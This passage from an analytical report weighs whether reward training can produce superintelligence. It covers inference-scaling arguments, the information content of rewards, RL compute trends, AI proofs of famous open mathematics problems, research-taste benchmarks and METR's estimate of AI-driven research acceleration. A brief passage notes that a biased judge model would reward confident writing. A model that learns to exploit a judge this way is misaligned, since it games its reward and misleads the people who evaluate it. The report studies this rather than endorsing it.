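### Better reasoning or longer reasoning

A related argument is that reward training helps mostly by making long answers useful, and users have to pay for the extra length. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably built from it. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Sonnet 3.7 scored 6 points higher than Sonnet 3.6 when their answers were about the same length. Letting Sonnet 3.7 write up to 30 times as much added another 28 points. Ord therefore attributes 82 per cent of the total gain to longer reasoning, and calculates shares of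 63 and 92 per cent on two other benchmarks.

These percentages are useful for working out who pays. A developer pays for training once, but someone has to pay for 30 times as many tokens every time the model works on a hard problem. The percentages are less useful for explaining the improvement. Ord agrees that reward training made the longer reasoning productive, so the older model would not have gained the same 28 points by writing 30 times as much.

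Long reasoning also gets cheaper over time. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics. That December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by only about a factor of three. If costs fell tenfold a year, the faster end of Epoch's estimate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

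Part of this fall in price comes from smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones. These models tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, so the real savings may be smaller. Even so, Ord's point applies most strongly to the newest abilities, and the price of any particular ability seems unlikely to stay high.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects that a model may also use more tokens because it is doing bigger jobs. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt proposes comparing a model's cost with what a person would charge. Suppose a model spends $5 on a job that would cost $100 from a person, and its successor spends $50 on a job that would cost $1,000. The bill is ten times larger, but it is still 5 per cent of what the person would charge. If the successor instead needed $50 for the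 original $100 job, inference scaling of that kind would eventually make AI uneconomic. Greenblatt's conclusion became a later title for the piece, *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*.

Reward training can also shorten reasoning. Meta penalised Muse Spark for thinking too long. On AIME, the model first improved by writing longer solutions, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and finally improved further by lengthening its solutions again. The drop in tokens is hard to explain if training only teaches a model to make use of more tokens.

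### How much information a reward carries

Ord's third argument is about how much a model can learn from each token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in October 2025, measures this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Naming one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. Late in pretraining, a network can already infer most of that information from the context, so seeing the actual token adds only about 3 bits.

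A right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit for a whole attempt, and only if the model succeeds half the time. For a success rate p, the average information is

−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

If the model succeeds once in 16 attempts, as in the earlier example of adding primes, each result carries about 0.34 bits on average. At one success in 1,000 attempts, it carries about 0.01. Attempts on hard mathematics problems take 10,000 tokens or more, so the reward gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. Long software tasks can take a million tokens, which lowers the maximum to 0.000001 bits per token. Ord estimates that reward training provides between 1,000 and a million times less information than pretraining for the same compute.

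Ord calls these upper limits on what a model could learn. A reward that gives partial credit can carry more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since learning whether a proof works is more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

AlphaZero became highly skilled at chess with very little information from rewards. The result of a chess game (a win, a draw or a loss) carries at most about 1.6 bits, so the results of its 44 million games came to less than 9 megabytes. Its search supplied the detailed examples it learned from. Language models have no equally reliable search in most fields, but AlphaZero shows that the number of bits in the rewards does not limit how skilled a system can become.

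The argument is more convincing as a prediction about breadth. Ord expects reward training to make models very strong at the tasks developers choose, with fewer unexpected gains elsewhere. Pretraining gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 abilities their developers had not planned, because the text covered almost every subject. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at individual games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. If the same holds for reasoning models, more reward training would take them well past experts in some fields while barely improving them in others, and they would fall short of superintelligence as this report defines it.

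### How much compute is left to add

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the compute used for reward training could not keep growing at its early pace for long. OpenAI had used ten times as much for o3 as for o1, released four months earlier. If reward training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would use as much compute as the largest complete training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was increasing about fourfold a year.

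Epoch AI had to guess the starting point from a few published models. It estimated that DeepSeek used about 6 × 10²³ operations in reward training for R1, while the largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶, about 170 times as many. Closing that gap would require a little over two tenfold increases in reward-training compute, or 7 to 11 months if each took three to five months. After that, a tenfold increase would take about 20 months.

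Other models had used much less compute for reward training. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra it was under 1 per cent of the compute used to pretrain the original base model, and for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning under 0.01 per cent. Developers had first trained both on solutions from other reasoning models, so both relied partly on the results of earlier reward training. The figure for DeepSeek is uncertain. Epoch AI put R1's share at about 20 per cent, while Khatri and colleagues give 3.75 per cent for R1-Zero, based on DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours.

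Evidence from 2026 suggests that at least some developers have reached the point Epoch AI described. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor disclosed that it used more compute for reward training of its coding model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model. Composer 1.5 received 20 times as much reward training as the previous version, which used the same base. These comparisons don't give the absolute amount of compute, and one coding model doesn't show how much OpenAI or Anthropic use for their largest models.

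OpenAI's releases suggest how much developers gained from post-training while it was cheap to scale up. SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip and AI industries, reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, and that 18 months of improvement therefore came from post-training alone. This is evidence against the view that post-training soon stops improving a fixed base model, although the gains may reflect better data and methods as well as more compute. SemiAnalysis adds that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems, so it can improve the base model again too.

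Developers could also enlarge their final training runs without buying more chips. Epoch AI found that these runs use only a minority of the research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Moving more compute to a final run would mean giving up other work, including experiments that might find a more efficient way to train.

### Whether one more scale-up would break the trend

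Some people expect performance to jump because of better training environments rather than more compute. They think developers have scaled up reward training using crude environments. An environment consists of a task, the setting in which a model attempts it, and a program that scores the result. For a software task, it might be a copy of a codebase with a bug to fix and a set of hidden tests.

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt doubts that better RL environments will push progress above the existing trend. Developers had been improving their environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, so the trend already includes much of that benefit. Steady trends in AI come from many advances that each feel enormous to the people working on them, and progress would slow if such advances stopped. Greenblatt counts perhaps two breakthroughs in about 20 years that clearly broke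 the trend: deep learning at substantial scale and, less certainly, large-scale generative pretraining.

One reply is that companies only recently began to take training environments seriously. Greenblatt answers that companies have to take the effort from other work that was nearly as valuable, so the shift should not make progress jump suddenly. Another reply is that companies have been making serious mistakes in their largest runs and will soon correct them. Greenblatt expects such mistakes to continue, because each new run is larger than any the company has done before. Even correcting an error that wasted three-quarters of the compute would add only about half a year of normal progress.

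The possibility that AI will build its own environments is harder to dismiss, because a model that makes better training tasks could help produce a stronger model, which would make better tasks still. Greenblatt accepts that this could speed up progress but expects it to happen gradually, with models helping people build environments long before they can do it alone. Microsoft AI has since described an example of such help. It filtered 102 million public code changes down to 4.87 million with linked bug reports or feature requests, then used an AI agent to turn selected changes into working software environments. Human programmers had written the code changes and most of their tests, so the agent was adapting existing work more than inventing new tasks.

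Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Greenblatt calculates that $1 billion, about a twentieth of what a leading company might spend in a year, would pay for a million environments at $1,000 each. Training on one difficult software task might involve 100 to 1,000 attempts costing $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 in total. It would therefore be reasonable to spend a similar amount building the task, especially if developers can reuse it for several models.

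Even without a jump, progress would be fast. Using a simple extrapolation of the 2025 trend, Greenblatt projected that within three years models would complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month. Greenblatt guessed that this would make AI research substantially more productive, but thought progress at that rate was unlikely to fully automate it in less than three years.

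## What AI's results in mathematics show

Open problems in mathematics test reasoning models in a way that benchmarks can't. Nobody had solved them, so the training text couldn't have contained a solution, and a computer can often check a proof completely. In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems.

### The unit distance conjecture

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points on a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1, each point has four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2n pairs. Each point also has twelve others at distance 5 (three across and four up, for example), so shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size puts these at distance 1 and gives about 6n pairs. Paul Erdős used ever larger distances to show in 1946 that the number of pairs can grow slightly faster than any fixed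 multiple of n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that none reaches n^(1+ε) pairs for a fixed ε above zero as n grows.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. The model was unreleased and OpenAI was evaluating it at the time, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) then presented a simpler version of the proof, with comments from nine mathematicians. It reports that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people afterwards improved only the exposition. Even a shortened record of the model's reasoning runs to more than 75,000 words, according to *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动* (南, 2026).

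The gain is tiny. In the simplified proof, ε is about 6 × 10^-38, so n would need about 5 × 10^36 digits before the extra factor n^ε reached 2. This still disproves the conjecture, which ruled out any fixed positive ε, however small.

The proof starts from Erdős's grid. Each grid point can stand for a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The natural generalisation is to choose a richer number system, called a number field, and take more and more points from it. Sawin, one of the nine, shows that this only gives Erdős's bound again for any fixed field, so a mathematician who tried it would see no reason to go on. The model instead kept the size of the numbers bounded and let the degree of the field grow, which is like adding more and more dimensions before projecting the points back onto the plane. Tsimerman, another of the nine, had once looked for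 a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had also thought of letting the degree increase, but that seemed "very scary", and the approach often doesn't work out.

Much of the rest was already in the literature, including the infinite sequences of fields the proof needs. Wood thinks the same group of experts would have found the counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier and asked them to look for one. Most experts believed the conjecture, so nobody had a reason to do this.

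### Ten thousand agents, or one

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which is about a century of work for a single agent if all of them ran throughout.

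*Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) describes a dispute over how much of the idea came from people. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's recent prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced the model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result in November. Their result needs no outside force, and they also relied heavily on AI.

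OpenAI's next release needed far less computation per problem. On 6 October it published results on 372 open problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays the company's statement that nearly all came from one agent given one prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give more of the details:

| | OpenAI's October results |
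| --- | --- |
| Problems attempted | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a result | 372 (9%) |
| Of those, fully solved | 63% |
| Of those, solved in special cases | 27% |
| Results with a complete computer-checked proof | 42% |
| Average computation per result | about 3 hours, very roughly $100 to $1,000 |

If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000 with the failures included. That is still less than a mathematician earns in a few months. The proofs that were not checked by computer are less certain. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of them and repaired 14.

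### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. They are known to lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. Their positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

In August a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it, but raised the known minimum share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) says the company did not expect the techniques Claude used to lead to a proof.

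In October OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Mathematicians had previously ruled them out only in a narrowing sliver at the edge. The 199-page proof was an exception to OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took much more than three hours of computation.

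Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. Both results limit the error in the standard prediction of how many primes lie below a given number. There are about 2.8 × 10^14 primes below 10^16. Leaving aside smaller factors, the October result limits the error there to about 10^14, a large fraction of the count, while the Riemann hypothesis limits it to about 10^8.

Human guidance mattered more here than in the unit distance proof. Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since student days and chose the approach of taking two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting and finding the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude worked out much of what followed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

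*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps. The estimate shows that certain sums over primes stay below a bound only slightly larger than √x throughout long intervals. A zero to the right of the centre line would eventually push the sums above that bound, so no such zero can exist, and the symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left. The proof gets the estimate by chaining together about √x theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting a chain of that length. The proof also uses the theory of Galois representations and Iwasawa theory, two established parts of number theory.

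### A five-page counterexample

In December Anthropic posted a paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. A rotation of ordinary space maps its axis to itself. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space similarly maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. The paper constructs an operator that doesn't. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), from the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

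### How many famous problems fell

These results are too numerous to put down to luck. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

The count also tests the common suspicion that AI's successes are mostly counterexamples. Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the nine who wrote about the unit distance result, at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He felt "a big relief" when he learned that it was a disproof. A machine might find a counterexample by trying many constructions until one works, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea.

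But the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples looks wrong. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. I wouldn't read much into that small difference. The share in OpenAI's October release was also about a fifth (78 of 372).

Neither count is strong evidence of how reliable the models are. OpenAI's model made no progress on nine out of ten of the problems it tried in October, and djbinder's figures include only problems that somebody solved.

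### New combinations of known techniques

For those who expect no ceiling near human level, these results are some of the most direct evidence available. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks that AI has overtaken people in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, on why the Riemann hypothesis is special. After earlier results, one could ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the result to watch for. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

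A sceptic can accept all this and say that the models searched very hard through combinations of known techniques. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than any human could. Zador adds that mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that amounts to a new type of mathematics.

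The published accounts mostly support the part about known techniques. The October paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also proves a new sieve (a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after removing multiples of primes). In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a personal favourite trick in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer calls the solutions deeply creative, and remarks that mathematicians also have only a few tricks, which they use again and again. A standard of originality that excludes recombining known techniques would therefore exclude most human mathematics too.

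Others who have read the proofs think they contain more than recombination. Shankar, one of the nine, concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas", and Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that the October papers contain clever new ideas that mathematicians could use in many ways. According to Zador, the mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. The proof seems to fit the second description quite well.

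The evidence for brute search is more mixed. The first version of the Riemann proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Williams thinks that is probably more Lean than people have ever written. But the length of the finished proof doesn't show how long Claude searched for it. A version posted five days later had 76,000 lines, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with computer checks. The paper on invariant subspaces is five pages long, but it could have taken any amount of searching.

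There is a 75,000-word record of the model's search on the unit distance problem. Shankar found that the model ran quickly through ideas from many areas, spent most of its effort on counterexamples, and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea. Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, attributes the success to "superhuman levels of patience" combined with knowledge of a vast range of techniques. Deep Blue examined many millions of chess positions a second, but a record of this length has room for perhaps a few hundred ideas, so the model must have been good at choosing which ones to try.

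Gowers suggests a way to make this more precise. Imagine giving an expert hints, such as "look for a counterexample", until the expert can finish the proof. If the shortest sufficient set of hints takes k bits to write down, and working out the proof from them takes time t, then the difficulty is roughly

difficulty = 2^k + t

because an expert without hints could try all 2^k possibilities. With 10 bits, that is about a thousand possibilities. With 40, it is about a trillion. Being able to try a million times as many possibilities as a person therefore extends a searcher's reach by only about 20 bits. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needs a fairly short set of hints, and that the proof by Guth and Katz of a related result on distances, which brought several surprising ideas into the subject, would need a much longer one.

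If AI's only strength were patience, it should keep solving problems that need only short hints and fail on the rest. In May, Gowers expected that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians could not dismiss as easier than they had looked. The October and November results seem to support his prediction, but nobody has measured how long a set of hints those problems would need, and Alpöge supplied some of the hints for the Riemann hypothesis.

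### Why the proofs can't show what reward training added

The fact that a proof is new to mathematicians doesn't show that it was beyond the base model's reach. Gowers's measure expresses that reach in bits. A model that finds the right ideas once in 1,024 attempts is in effect 10 bits short of a proof. If training raises its success rate to one in four, it is 2 bits short. The dispute about elicitation is over how many bits short the base model was, which we can't determine from the finished proof.

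The laboratories keep their training recipes secret, so outsiders don't know whether the models behind these proofs had better pretraining than earlier ones, more reward training, more worked solutions in mid-training, or all of these. Inference compute also varied. The September proof took up to 880,000 agent-hours and a typical October result about three, but the problems were different, so the comparison doesn't show how much the model had improved. OpenAI released prompts for only ten of the 372 October results, along with condensed summaries of the model's attempts rather than its full reasoning.

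A proper test would give the same problems, tools and budget to the same model before its reward training. No laboratory seems to have published one. The closest is an experiment in *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the unit distance problem without internet access. A program coordinated many agents over 15 rounds of exploration, passing partial results and failed attempts from each round to the next. The agents arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution and wrote a 22-page draft.

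This suggests that well-organised inference can make up for some of the difference between a released model and an unreleased one. However, the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false, which may have influenced how they set up the search. The experiment also provides no evidence about reward training. The paper calls Gemini its "base model", meaning the model that the agents run on, but Gemini is a finished product that has been through post-training.

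A real comparison of the base and trained models would be expensive. Suppose the base model could solve one of the October problems once in 10,000 attempts. At $100 to $1,000 an attempt, a single success would cost about $1 million to $10 million. The base model would also need help to work for hours as an agent, and researchers would disagree about whether that help had taught it anything. But automatic proof checking rules out the lucky guesses that were a problem in the AIME experiments, and a laboratory could start with easier open problems, which the trained model often solves. If the base model solved a fair share of those on the same budget, that would be far better evidence for elicitation than any result on a school competition. If it failed even with a thousand times the budget, it would be hard to argue that reward training had only made an existing ability reliable.

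### Proving theorems and asking questions

People posed all the problems described so far. In August, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that choosing problems is a large part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence that AI can do it well.

Part of the argument is numerical. There are 10^160 possible lines of 80 characters using 100 symbols. A machine that processed one line every microsecond for 100 trillion years would get through about 3 × 10^27. Even if it could prove anything instantly, it would almost certainly never come across the unit distance problem. Mathematicians must therefore have some way of finding good questions while skipping nearly all the bad ones.

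Ord also measures a question's contribution in bits. A theorem that answers a yes-or-no question contains only one bit more than the question, so most of the theorem's information was already in the question. But this measure covers only the theorem's statement and leaves out the proof, and the one-bit answer to Erdős's question took 80 years to find.

More importantly for reward training, nobody has a program that can score a question. A proof is right or wrong, but the value of a question may take decades to become clear. Ord therefore sees no obvious reason for models to have learned to ask good questions, unless they picked up the skill in pretraining or while learning to prove things. The same goes for opening new fields, which Ord considers the most important work in the history of mathematics. Someone could have explained the key ideas of curved or four-dimensional geometry to Euclid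 in an afternoon, yet people took another two thousand years to think of them.

Patel (2026) replied in November, a week before the Riemann proof, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel accepts Ord's description but argues that the missing abilities matter less than Ord implies, because AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions or find new fields. Patel calls what the models do "search-and-match discovery" and argues that it will be worth even more in AI research than in mathematics. Patel also grants that progress has been skewed towards results such as counterexamples, which is a larger concession than djbinder's figures warrant.

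Ord and Patel hardly disagree about what AI can do. Both think mathematicians want understanding more than lists of settled conjectures. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) describes this view as widespread among mathematicians, for whom a proof used to be a good sign that someone had understood something. Ord and Patel disagree about how much the missing abilities matter. They matter a good deal for superintelligence as this report defines it, because asking questions and building theories are among the tasks at which the best human experts excel.

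But I think Ord separates proving from asking too sharply. Finding a long proof requires asking smaller questions along the way, such as which special case to try or what would have to be true for an approach to work. Alon and colleagues quote a passage from the unit distance model's output about whether the enormous degree of certain constructions might yield counterexamples. The passage concludes, "Number fields deserve a closer look." This was a good question that most experts had not pursued. Reward training can reinforce such questions because they lead to proofs that a program can check.

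It is much less clear that the skill extends to choosing the goal. djbinder's ranking can't settle this, because it is based on how often people had already written about a problem. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. One sign of that ability would be mathematicians dropping their own problems to work on ones a model had posed.

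## Whether the gains extend to AI research and work that is hard to check

A superintelligence would have to be good at far more than proofs. Most of what experts do, including choosing a research problem, has no program to score it. Reward training could still lead to superintelligence in two ways. The skill models gain on checkable problems might carry over to other work, or it might make them good enough at AI research to find better ways of training.

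### From mathematics to other subjects

In 2025 Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* In most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not transfer to other subjects. Transfer seemed to depend on the training method. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, reward training also helped in other subjects, while supervised fine-tuning often made it lose general abilities. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, reward training on mathematics also made Qwen better at science questions and planning.

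Science questions and planning puzzles have answers that a program can check, so these results don't show that the skill extends to work without such answers. According to 张, Schulman told Patel's panel in September that this kind of transfer does happen, but that nobody had reason to expect it beforehand and it is hard to predict when it will occur. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

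Developers can also replace the checking program with a model that judges the answers, but training is then limited by how well that model judges. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models judge AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs in which experienced researchers had strongly preferred one proposal. They estimate that another researcher would agree with these preferences 77 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

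If a developer rewarded proposals using such a judge, four comparisons in ten would reinforce the worse proposal. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out over many comparisons, making training slow but not useless. Consistent mistakes are worse, because if a judge always favours confident writing, the model will learn to write confidently.

### Longer tasks and harder judgements

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon would reach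 a working month in nine or ten months and a working year in a little under two years.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon would become 12 or 62 hours. The doubling time could also be biased if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

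METR's November tests also included work that calls for judgement. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the evaluations and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. In another test, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

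Kinniment and colleagues did find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, so these results look more like a delay than a fixed limit. "Useful" is also a threshold, so models' evaluation designs could improve a good deal before the first one met it.

### Who runs the better experiments

AI researchers use "taste" for the ability to pick good problems, design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests experiment design and drawing conclusions on eight tasks from AI research, including selecting pretraining data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model under test describes each experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single GPU and reports the results, so the first model's programming skill doesn't raise its score. The model under test has 40 hours of GPU time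 to get the best score it can.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind to attempt the same tasks with the same coding model. The experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt at each task served as the baseline. If that expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" would be 2.

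Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including the GPU, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months.

The best models' final scores, measured from a naive starting solution, have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible because scores usually rise slowly late in a run. A model that ends only slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. The faster trend therefore describes savings in compute and doesn't show that research ability doubles every three months.

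TasteVal also gives the model a quick and accurate score for each attempt, which real research often lacks. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and told the model only that one existed. The multiplier of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. This comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts had seen their scores, and with four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. If Opus 5.5's multiplier fell as much, it would perform about as well as the experts.

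The strongest experts were also more careful to rule out chance. They first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted. Some adjusted the settings of a known recipe, many combined published components, and a few changed a component. None introduced a component that wasn't in the literature. None of the experts' solutions did either, since 20 per cent were adjusted recipes, 72 per cent were combinations and 8 per cent were modifications. The lack of new components in the models' solutions is therefore weak evidence for the elicitation view. Within 40 GPU-hours, recombination was evidently enough to match the experts and sometimes beat them.

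Other tests measure how well models choose problems, a part of taste that TasteVal leaves out. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. The test measures how well a model predicts what a field will publish, so a proposal better than anything people tried would also score badly. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

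### How much faster one company's research has become

Benchmarks can't show whether a laboratory gets more done. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to showing this. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

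The published estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
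| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Unreleased models matter to the estimate. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate, but the internal models do not.

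Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The index consists mostly of tasks with clear answers, so the finding is weaker evidence about progress on other work.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup of the researchers themselves. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a METR staff member who did not work on the assessment, works this out in steps. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more training compute. If each had contributed one unit a year, doubling the total from two to four with compute still adding one would require three units from software, triple its earlier contribution. Cotra estimates the multiple for this step at 2 to 3.

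Software progress in turn depends on labour and on compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally:

software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With no extra compute, tripling software progress therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to roughly 10 times because improvements get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. These figures are close, but both are uncertain. Cotra's would change a great deal under a different assumption about experiment compute, and the staff's relies on people judging their own productivity, which they often do poorly.

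### How AI research could remove a ceiling

If models are already this useful for AI research, it may matter less whether reward training adds abilities or only elicits them. Even if it only elicits them, and each base model sets a ceiling, a model below that ceiling might still find a better architecture, better data or a new training method. The next model would then have a higher ceiling or none.

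Patel gave a version of this argument in November, having changed from expecting superintelligence in perhaps a decade to expecting it by 2030:

1. AI already speeds up AI research.
2. AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does.
3. Models as good as the best human AI researchers are therefore at most a couple of years away.
4. They will compress many years of progress into one.
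5. The resulting systems will match the best experts in every field.

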